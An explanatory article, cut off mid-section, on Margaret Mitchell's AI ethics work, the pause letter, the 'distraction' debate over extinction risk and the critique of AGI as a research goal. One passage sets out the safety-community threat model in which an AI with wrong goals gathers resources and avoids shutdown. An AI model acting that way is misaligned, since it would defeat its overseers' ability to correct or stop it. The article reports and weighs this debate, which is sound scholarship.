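# Margaret Mitchell's critique of AGI hype and of the extinction-risk framing of AI

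## Mitchell's work before 2023 and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

Margaret Mitchell is an American computer scientist who studies how programs produce language and how they affect people. She is chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, and has published more than 100 papers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Margaret Mitchell*. (Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who also writes about the limits of AI, is a different person.) Outside her field, Margaret Mitchell is known mainly for two arguments. One is that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from present harms, meaning the damage deployed systems already do. The other is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested name for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, is too ill-defined to guide research.

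Mitchell made both arguments most prominently from 2023 on, but much of the reasoning behind them is older. It comes from the years she spent building AI systems at large companies and finding flaws in those systems.

### From image captions to "Ethical AI"

Mitchell trained as a linguist and wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Aberdeen on generating descriptions of visible objects. She joined Microsoft in 2013 and worked on software that describes photographs, including an app that describes scenes aloud to blind users. Mitchell (2024) recalled the excitement of those years in *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony for a US Senate subcommittee. Neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, had just become practical, and she secretly kept eight graphics chips in a closet for extra computing power.

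In 2015 Mitchell gave her system a series of photographs of an explosion at an oil storage terminal that had wounded dozens of people, and the system generated a comment about how great the scene was. She attributed this to a positive bias in the training data, which came from sources such as online photo albums. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) described another such failure, in which a system captioned a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". The networks had worked normally, in that they reproduced what their data made likely, and adding more data of the same kind would not have helped.

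Mitchell moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full time. There she helped develop a method for removing bias in which a second network is trained to predict a person's group from the first network's output, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. In late 2017 she founded a small team that she called Ethical AI, and in September 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru joined as co-lead. Earlier that year, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial software for classifying gender in photographs was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Some of the team's work was small and practical. For instance, Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, and Google removed gendered pronouns from the feature after a team member raised the problem with the product's engineers.

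### Model cards

Mitchell told the Senate that Google rewarded staff for launching things, and that preventing a scandal doesn't earn anyone a promotion. So she looked for an ethical practice that a team could launch. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed one in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019.

A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. It has nine sections:

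- model details, such as the developer, date, version and type;
- intended use, including uses for which the model is unsuitable;
- factors that may change performance, from skin type to camera and lighting;
- metrics, and why the developer chose them;
- evaluation data;
- training data, as far as the developer can disclose it;
- quantitative results;
- ethical considerations;
- caveats and recommendations.

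The proposal departs most from usual practice in the results section, where developers are to report performance separately for each relevant subgroup. An average can hide poor performance on a small group. For example, if a hypothetical face detector fails on 1% of one group and 30% of another, and the second group makes up a twentieth of the test set, the overall error rate is only about 2.5%. Mitchell and colleagues cited similar problems in older fields. Engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts, and testing drugs only on men had led to overdosing in women.

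"Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for results for combinations of groups as well as for single groups, and cites a failed 1976 discrimination suit against General Motors as the reason. The judges noted that the company hired women, as secretaries, and Black people, as factory workers. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women could get neither job, and looking at women or Black people as a whole did not reveal this. The paper's sample card for a smile detector shows a milder version of the problem. Among older men, an unusually large share of the faces that the model labelled as smiling were not. Among men as a whole, the more common error was missing real smiles.

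Different groups care more about different errors. In surveillance, operators want few missed detections while the people being watched want few false alarms, so a model card should list both error rates and explain which one the developer prioritized.

Mitchell and her co-authors conceded that a model card's reliability depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in, and they suggested outside audits alongside it. Adoption was quick but uneven. In August 2021 Bloomberg reported an estimate from the head of Hugging Face that about a quarter of the 20,000 projects on the platform used model cards. *What's documented in AI* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that having one had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. That is evidence that users value the cards, but download counts can't show whether the cards prevent harm.

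### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper together. Gebru brought in Mitchell and other members of the Google team. They ran no new experiments, and according to Simonite, Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring.

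In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used "language model" narrowly, to mean a system trained to predict a word, character or other piece of text from the text around it. Their examples included Google's BERT (2019), with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, and Google's Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion. They asked what burdens this growth in model size imposed and who bore them.

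They put environmental harm first. Drawing on earlier measurements, they reported that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure covers an automated search through many possible network designs. They gave a much smaller estimate for a single training run of the basic BERT model, roughly the energy of one flight across America. Their argument about fairness does not depend on either number. They argued that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan suffer the effects of a warming climate, while companies build the largest models for English and nothing comparable for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

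The second claim was that training data, which developers mostly collected from the web, can be huge without being representative. The developers of GPT-2 found pages by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the data even less representative. One widely used collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost some text from sites that gay and transgender people had built for themselves. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the wider problem of datasets that nobody documented at the start and that are now too large to document afterwards. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the beginning and collecting only as much data as that budget covers, which extends the idea behind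 model cards from models to the data used to train them.

Models absorb what such data contain. BERT, for example, linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and GPT-3 could produce abusive text from harmless prompts. Bender and colleagues described several ways this could cause harm. Readers may absorb stereotypes, classifiers built on the models may treat people unfairly without anyone noticing, and extremists may fill message boards with generated posts from fake sympathisers. The published evidence for biased output was already strong in 2021, but there was less evidence that it led to these harms, and much of that part of the argument is a forecast.

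Their fourth claim, about meaning, gave the paper its title. People understand one another by guessing what the other person intends, and they cannot easily stop doing so when a machine has produced the text. Fluent output therefore looks as if someone meant it, but Bender and colleagues held that nobody did. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by the probabilities with which those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning." Mistaken trust of this kind had already caused harm when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

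The claim that language models don't understand language has two kinds of support, one experimental and one philosophical. When researchers removed accidental clues from language tests, they found that models had been relying on those clues. That finding is about particular models and might not apply to later ones. The philosophical argument is that language pairs form with meaning but training data contain only form, so a model of any size has no access to meaning. Opponents reply that text carries traces of the world it describes, and that a system may have to represent some of that world to predict text well. The two sides disagree about whether meaning can be recovered from form, and scale alone doesn't settle that question.

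The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) fairly points out that the phrase described plain text predictors, which differ greatly from current models. The magazine slightly overstates its case when it says that fine-tuning models for particular tasks was "in its infancy" at that time, since Bender and colleagues already treated fine-tuning as a standard method. Training models on people's ratings to hold conversations and follow instructions became widespread later. Mitchell returned in 2026 to the question of what the metaphor covers.

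A less famous passage, on wasted effort, is closer to Mitchell's later arguments. Bender and colleagues wrote that researchers were spending their time trying to beat language tests with ever larger models, taking time away from other methods and from most of the world's languages. They ended with a warning about machines that imitate people, calling work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". Their closing list of dangers includes stereotyping, extremism and wrongful arrest, but not human extinction.

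### The departure from Google

In November 2020 a Google executive told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her own name if the company explained who had reviewed the work and how, and said that otherwise she would leave at a later date. Google ended her employment at once, which it called a resignation and she called a firing. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said the paper fell short of the company's standard, partly because its section on energy left out newer work on efficiency, but the conference's reviewers accepted it. Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support the case that Google could police itself. In the published version she appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", affiliated with "The Aether".

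Mitchell was convinced that racism and sexism lay behind Gebru's removal, and she wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of security policy, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reported that on the day she was fired, she wrote that her team was "being increasingly punished" for the trauma of Gebru's firing. Her union of Google workers had already voiced concern about retaliation, according to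 Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021).

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, since press reports from both sides describe an automated search. They differ on what the files were and why Google acted, and Google's statement did not list the files. Writers who say that Google fired Mitchell for the parrots paper leave out several events between the paper and her firing.

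News of Mitchell's move to Hugging Face came that August. She said she wanted a company where she would not have to retrofit ethics. She also took charge of data governance for BigScience, a collaboration of universities and other organisations on language models, which suggests she did not oppose the technology itself. In Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021), she called herself "very tech-positive" but favoured regulation and a slower, more deliberate pace. Her five-year goal was to give people a way to contest how datasets and models represent them.

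### Two research communities

By then Mitchell was a leading figure in AI ethics, a research community centred on present harms and accountability. Its members would describe their work as finding out whom a system fails, who profits from it and who can hold the developer accountable. Early on, they gathered at a workshop on fairness in machine learning that began in 2014. Moritz Hardt, a co-founder, told Simonite that colleagues found the subject silly because they assumed that people were biased and algorithms weren't. Technology companies soon began sponsoring the field and hiring its researchers. The events at Google damaged that relationship, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a co-author of the model cards paper, concluded that "true accountability needs to come from the outside".

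The other community, AI safety, focuses on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its members would say they are preparing for a problem that humanity may get only one chance to solve. Several companies are trying to build AGI, but developers cannot yet specify exactly what they want from a system or check what it has learned to pursue. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. The worst outcome on this view is that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, a danger known as extinction risk or existential risk.

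Some people in AI safety also accept longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Longtermists argue that if a trillion people might live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. Critics answer that nobody can check whether a given action lowers that chance by one in a million or raises it by as much. Fear of extinction does not require longtermism, though, since the deaths of the eight billion people now alive would be reason enough to worry.

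Gebru had expressed the ethics side's impatience bluntly in a 2016 post, writing "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world". She worried instead that her profession was narrow and arrogant. Safety researchers could reply that the absence of a harm so far is poor evidence about systems that do not exist yet. The underlying disagreements are about whether current methods lead to AGI and whether attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other. Relatively few people outside the two fields had reason to take sides before the pause letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems.

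Mitchell is less partisan than that history might suggest. In her Senate testimony, she acknowledged the divide but wrote that "the solutions are largely the same". She reasoned that a model's behaviour depends on its training data. She argued that a model is most likely to activate weapons while producing false explanations if its data contain something similar, so controlled experiments on data would help with both kinds of harm. Many safety researchers would welcome these experiments but doubt her premise, since a system rewarded for reaching a goal might find a method that is not in its data. Mitchell noted in the same testimony that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things their data do not contain.

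## 2023 and 2024: the reply to the pause letter and the distraction argument

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, released the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

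The letter opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks". A footnote to that sentence cites twelve works in support, and the first is the Stochastic Parrots paper, which Mitchell co-wrote under her pseudonym. "Stochastic Parrots" does describe risks to society, but it traces them to systems that produce fluent text without understanding it, which is nearly the opposite of human-competitive intelligence.

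### Mitchell's objections and the four authors' statement

According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted a narrative that benefits FLI's supporters. She added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

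FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, answered the critics in the same article. He said that citing someone only implies that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. That doesn't help much here, because the paper is a poor fit for that sentence. FLI had a better answer on the practical point. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it proposed using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one.

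Elon Musk signed the letter, and his foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

On 31 March Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major (2023) published a longer reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed some of them in 2021. They also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the big decisions about AI, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley shouldn't either.

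They complained that these good ideas were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. By hype they meant phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which overstate what the systems can do and anthropomorphize them, or ascribe human traits to them. This wording matters, they said, because people who imagine a mind behind the text trust it too readily and blame the machine when they should blame the company that built it.

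The four listed three kinds of harm that they said the letter ignored:

- companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to build products that enrich a few firms;
- synthetic media spread quickly, reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information;
- power collects in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

The charge is mostly fair. The letter's signatories did raise propaganda and lost jobs, but as questions about what society should allow next. They did not mention discrimination or the people whose work goes into training data. The four also objected in a footnote that the letter listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, as though the damage were still hypothetical.

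They asked for regulation requiring companies to disclose when media are synthetic, to document and publish their training data and model architectures, and to answer for what their products generate. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems. None of these measures required a pause. The four described the race to build larger models as a series of profit-driven decisions that regulators could change, and they rejected the letter's suggestion that society needed time to "adapt".

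The policies in the pause letter and the reply are more similar than the documents' tone suggests. Both include watermarking, some form of liability, and a way for outsiders to check what developers do. They differ on which dangers justify these measures, and the pause letter has little on labour or data rights.

### Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement

A month later Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, retired from Google so he could speak freely. He told a conference that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us". In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), Mitchell said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She listed discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography as current harms and said, "He's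 skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off."

The story has no reply from Hinton, though he did say he had only recently changed his mind about how well these systems reason. That would explain why he hadn't warned about extinction earlier, but not his silence about Gebru, which was the sharper part of Mitchell's criticism. Neither part bears on whether his warning is correct. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and had signed the pause letter, took a position between them in the same story. He had talked for years about biased data, automated weapons and disrupted job markets, and he considered both the short-term and long-term dangers very serious.

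On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

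There is more reason to suspect the companies' motives with this statement than with the pause letter. OpenAI would have lost its lead if development had halted at GPT-4, whereas the statement, a single sentence about global priorities, committed its signatories to nothing. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Mitchell is not quoted as using that phrase.

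### The distraction argument

Many critics made what became known as the distraction argument, the claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms. It has several versions, which go roughly like this:

1. Public attention, legislators' time and research money are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of what is available for AI.
3. AI companies gain from that, since warnings about future systems make the technology look powerful and ask little of products already on sale.
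4. Present harms therefore go unaddressed.

The companies' gain would help explain why the talk continues, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The argument does assume that total attention to AI stays roughly fixed. Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings on AI a year, all about present harms. If four of them are given over to extinction, six are left for present harms. But if alarm about extinction leads the legislature to hold twenty hearings, eight of them about extinction, then twelve are about present harms, two more than before. Counting the extinction hearings isn't enough to tell whether they displaced hearings on present harms, because that requires an estimate of how many hearings there would have been without the alarm.

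People often conflate the claim that extinction warnings distract from other concerns with two other claims, that the warnings are self-serving and that extinction is implausible. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a warning can distract from other concerns even if it is sincere and accurate, and it can be true even if it is self-serving.

Mitchell's clearest claim that extinction talk causes distraction is in the March statement, where she and her three co-authors called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Her own remarks to Reuters and the Associated Press were about priorities, especially who is in a position to ignore current harm. She didn't claim in those remarks that extinction talk had led lawmakers to do less.

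Mitchell made weaker claims about self-interest than some of her allies did. She told Reuters that the letter's narrative benefits FLI's supporters, but people can benefit from a narrative they sincerely believe. TIME's profile of Mitchell (2023) says she thinks talk of the end of the world perversely helps the companies promoting AI, though the wording is the magazine's. In her interview with TIME, she said some companies seemed unable to see their own part in causing the problems they promised to prevent.

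Mitchell's public positions differ on how plausible extinction from AI is. The March 2023 statement dismissed "imaginary" digital minds and treated the risks as hypothetical. Eighteen months later, in her Senate testimony, she accepted that a model could cause worldwide existential harm. The two positions are compatible, since a system doesn't need a mind to set off a weapon, but anyone who had read only the 2023 statement would reasonably have concluded that she ruled extinction out.

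### Replies from the safety side

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied mainly that AI's current harms and its larger risks are "not mutually exclusive challenges". The FAQ in which it said this listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labour among the harms AI causes. In October 2023, FLI and the group Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for three American policies to address both current and future harms. The joint letter is better evidence that FLI wanted to address both than the FAQ, which FLI posted only after the critics had objected.

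Safety researchers also pointed out that many of the people giving warnings had no stake in AI companies. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) lists the philosophers Seth Lazar and Huw Price and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the early signatories. By FLI's count, more than 1,500 professors signed within days, but so did more than 1,800 chief executives. The distraction argument can also serve commercial interests, because it can suit a company that wants to avoid rules on its most powerful models. In the same Associated Press story in which Mitchell criticised Hinton, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said that talk of extinction was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts".

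Hendrycks, whose work the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that it is sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating. This responds to the claim that extinction is implausible, but not to the causal claim. He and Tegmark did not debate Mitchell directly in that article, since a reporter relayed their comments and neither addressed her by name.

The reply most favourable to cooperation is that some remedies serve both causes. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, AI systems already in use could influence how societies make decisions about climate change or nuclear war. The pause letter also cited this paper, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected to being cited, as Mitchell had. She told Reuters, "AI does not need to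 reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate ..."

The overlap has limits. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) were generally critical of the distraction argument, and Risto Uuk works for FLI, but they conceded that priorities can conflict. Removing bias and toxic text from a dataset is an obvious step for someone worried about current systems, but on some accounts of existential risk it would achieve nothing. Mitchell is also less worried than many safety researchers about misuse of freely available models. She told TIME that bad actors are limited by their need for a platform to distribute what they generate. This is a good point about disinformation, but it doesn't apply to weapons, where a single user can do the damage. Swoboda and colleagues cite a system for designing medicines that researchers repurposed to generate thousands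 of possible chemical warfare agents.

### What Mitchell asked Congress to do

Mitchell spent much of this period on proposals, which got less press than her criticisms. On 26 July 2023, she told House Democrats in *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell* (Mitchell, 2023) that the solutions for safe and ethical AI are "rather dry and boring". She recommended that developers state their goals before they start, measure and select the training data, evaluate the system on the groups and uses they can foresee, and document every stage. She said that the key skill is foresight and that companies are wrong to claim nobody can do it well. She thought people who had suffered discrimination were often the best at recognising where a new system would cause it.

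Besides bias, she warned the House Democrats about personalised manipulation of billions of people, including persuasion towards violence and scams aimed at older people. Safety researchers also worry about large-scale persuasion.

In her September 2024 testimony to the Senate, Mitchell described a chart that developers can use to foresee a system's uses and effects. The developer lists the people involved, separating those who use the system from those it affects, and splits each group into intended and unintended. The developer then pairs each of these four groups with the intended and unintended contexts of use and fills in every cell, with a further row for contexts in which the system will not work at all. In the case of the translation error that led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian man, a developer who had imagined only tourists and their hosts would have had to ask who else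 might use the software, on whose posts, and how a mistake could harm those people.

The chart is less useful for the failure safety researchers fear most. It sorts problems by who uses a system and in what context, and it labels the cells for intended users in intended contexts "beneficial technology". A system that pursues the wrong goal while doing its assigned job for an intended user would fall into one of those cells. Mitchell addressed that danger separately, through the research on training data described earlier.

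She paired foresight with due diligence, meaning reviewing earlier research and analysing risks before building anything. She gave Stochastic Parrots as an example. Due diligence would also include checking claims about a system's abilities before publishing them. Google said its PaLM model had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English, which was supposed to make its translations impressive, but she was sceptical. She wanted the law to require companies to document that they had done this work. Outside auditors could read the sensitive parts under confidentiality agreements, so companies would not have to reveal trade secrets to competitors. She also asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers, since American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and a way for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

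Mitchell said that due diligence could determine whether a technology "should be released or developed at all". The pause letter's signatories had written that labs should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Both positions require developers to make the case for safety before building. Mitchell would apply the test to each system and its foreseeable uses, whereas the letter set GPT-4 as a single threshold for everyone.

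### Testing the causal claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of the distraction argument so far. The two political scientists ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

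Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised the capability rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, though this effect was weaker in the third experiment. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

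In the second experiment, however, extinction headlines lowered participants' ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. They found no such drop in the larger third experiment. So the evidence is fairly strong that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation.

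These experiments are much weaker evidence about lawmakers and funders. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. The distraction argument depends on time and money being limited, and the rating scales don't include that limit. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes a similar distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

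The evidence on whether extinction talk distracted institutions consists mostly of examples, some for and some against. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement's warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. They argue that such talk hinders regulation of the harms AI does now. But their study reviewed the assumptions in 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, and did not measure where regulators' time or money went. The UK House of Lords, however, concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

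The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed credit for more attention overall, saying in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter had started a global conversation and listing the congressional hearings and stricter draft of the EU's AI law that followed. ChatGPT's popularity could explain much of that. Swoboda and colleagues cite signs that searches for AI ethics held steady or grew and that ethics organisations kept their funding. This rules out a collapse, but AI ethics might have grown faster without competition from concern about extinction risk.

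Both sides cite California's SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and that would have required safety testing of the largest models. Bareis and colleagues see it as a case of extinction fears shaping legislation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 while signing several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. Legislators had still spent time on the bill, but some of that time served Mitchell's cause, because the bill would also have made large AI companies legally liable for certain harms. She and her co-authors had asked in March 2023 for companies to be held accountable for what their systems do.

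## 2025: the case against AGI as the goal of AI research

Signers and critics of the pause letter had disagreed about how to control a technology that companies were already building. In 2025 Mitchell and fifteen co-authors addressed the more basic question of what AI researchers should be trying to build, and argued that it should not be AGI.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argued against making AGI the single overarching aim that guides the field. It was a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that the computer scientist Talia Ringer had proposed the project in spring 2023. The group included two researchers at Google and Shiri Dori-Hacohen,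 who, like Mitchell, had objected to being cited in the pause letter.

They collected nineteen accounts of AGI and related ideas from other writers, but ran no experiments and offered no definition of AGI themselves. One account requires machines that could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, and another requires a machine that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

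### The six traps

The paper's main claim is that talk of AGI aggravates six existing obstacles to choosing good research goals, which it calls traps.

An Illusion of Consensus arises when people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. News stories and marketing refer to AGI as though everyone knew what it was, but the paper quotes the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield as saying that "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like". Privacy and fairness are also contested terms, and many researchers who study fairness now accept that its definitions reflect incompatible values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to contested terms, but they want the same openness about AGI.

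The paper argues that vague concepts make weak experiments weaker, a problem it calls "Supercharging Bad Science". Its example is a 2022 study that presented its model as a step towards AGI and claimed the model showed "imagination" because it could link objects with their visual context. Nobody had checked whether that ability corresponds to imagination in people. The paper also criticizes researchers for experimenting without a hypothesis and then reporting the results as though they had tested one fixed in advance. Because AGI is so loosely defined, almost any result can count as progress towards it.

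Researchers fall into Presuming Value-Neutrality when they treat a goal as purely technical although it involves political or ethical choices. The example is "universal intelligence", Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's proposed measure of the intelligence of any machine. Calling an ability intelligent, like calling a person healthy, implies a view about what is worth having, and Legg and Hutter don't examine that view in their proposal.

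The Goal Lottery is named after the "hardware lottery", the idea that deep learning succeeded partly because chips that suited it happened to be available. In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives. For example, OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes money the measure of what research should achieve. The race for top benchmark scores is another example, since a high score brings prestige whether or not the model works better in practice.

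Developers incur Generality Debt when they call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. It works like technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by taking shortcuts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the number of tasks, the variety of data and performance on tasks absent from training. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but nobody can list those conditions for a system that is supposed to work anywhere.

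Mitchell described this one to Hendrix as "a bee in my bonnet". Developers train a model on newspapers, social media posts, fan fiction about the band NSYNC and pictures of cats, and then call the mixture general. Because they haven't looked at what is in it, they can't predict well what the model will do. "Stochastic Parrots" makes a similar complaint about undocumented data.

Normalized Exclusion covers the people left out of setting goals for AI research: affected communities, experts in other disciplines, and anyone who can't afford the computing power. The paper's example is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate $100 billion in profits. The two companies had privately defined success for a technology that OpenAI says should benefit all of humanity.

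In the discussion with Hendrix, Blili-Hamelin said that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI. The paper therefore has to show that pursuing AGI makes these problems worse, and it supports this only with examples. Comparing research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't would provide better evidence. The paper's strongest point is the Illusion of Consensus, because definitions of AGI plainly conflict. Mitchell went further than the paper when she told Hendrix that the pursuit of AGI leads people to abandon rigorous science altogether. Some of the replies below show that this claim is too strong.

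### Three recommendations and a rejected alternative

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues first ask researchers to state their goals in highly specific language, because otherwise the people who build a system can decide afterwards what the goal meant. They also want the field to pursue many goals and spread computing power more evenly among them. They allow that a single shared goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be for climate change, but think a research field shouldn't start from that assumption. Finally, they recommend giving more people a part in choosing the goals, including users, data annotators, experts from other fields and people the results will affect.

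Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the obvious alternative of keeping AGI as the goal and defining it properly. They admit this might work, but reject it for three reasons.

One argument is that AGI appeals to people as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having specific and varied goals. This will mainly persuade readers who already accept the recommendations. Another is that no definition, however careful, will strip "general" and "intelligence" of their associations, so interested parties will keep projecting utopias and catastrophes onto AGI to support their calls for power and money. This is the most convincing of the three arguments, and it is at least partly testable, since careful definitions now exist and anyone can check whether companies and forecasters use them.

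The remaining reason is that if AI needs an overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. But that goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already claims it. The paper answers that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers. But these methods measure particular benefits to particular people, so the specific goals would guide research, not the overarching one.

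### One system, four definitions

How much do the definitions differ in practice? Take GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from autumn 2026.

GPT-6 Astra is probably not AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter. It scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). However, freelance projects are a small part of the economy, and the charter doesn't specify which jobs count, at what cost, or with how much supervision.

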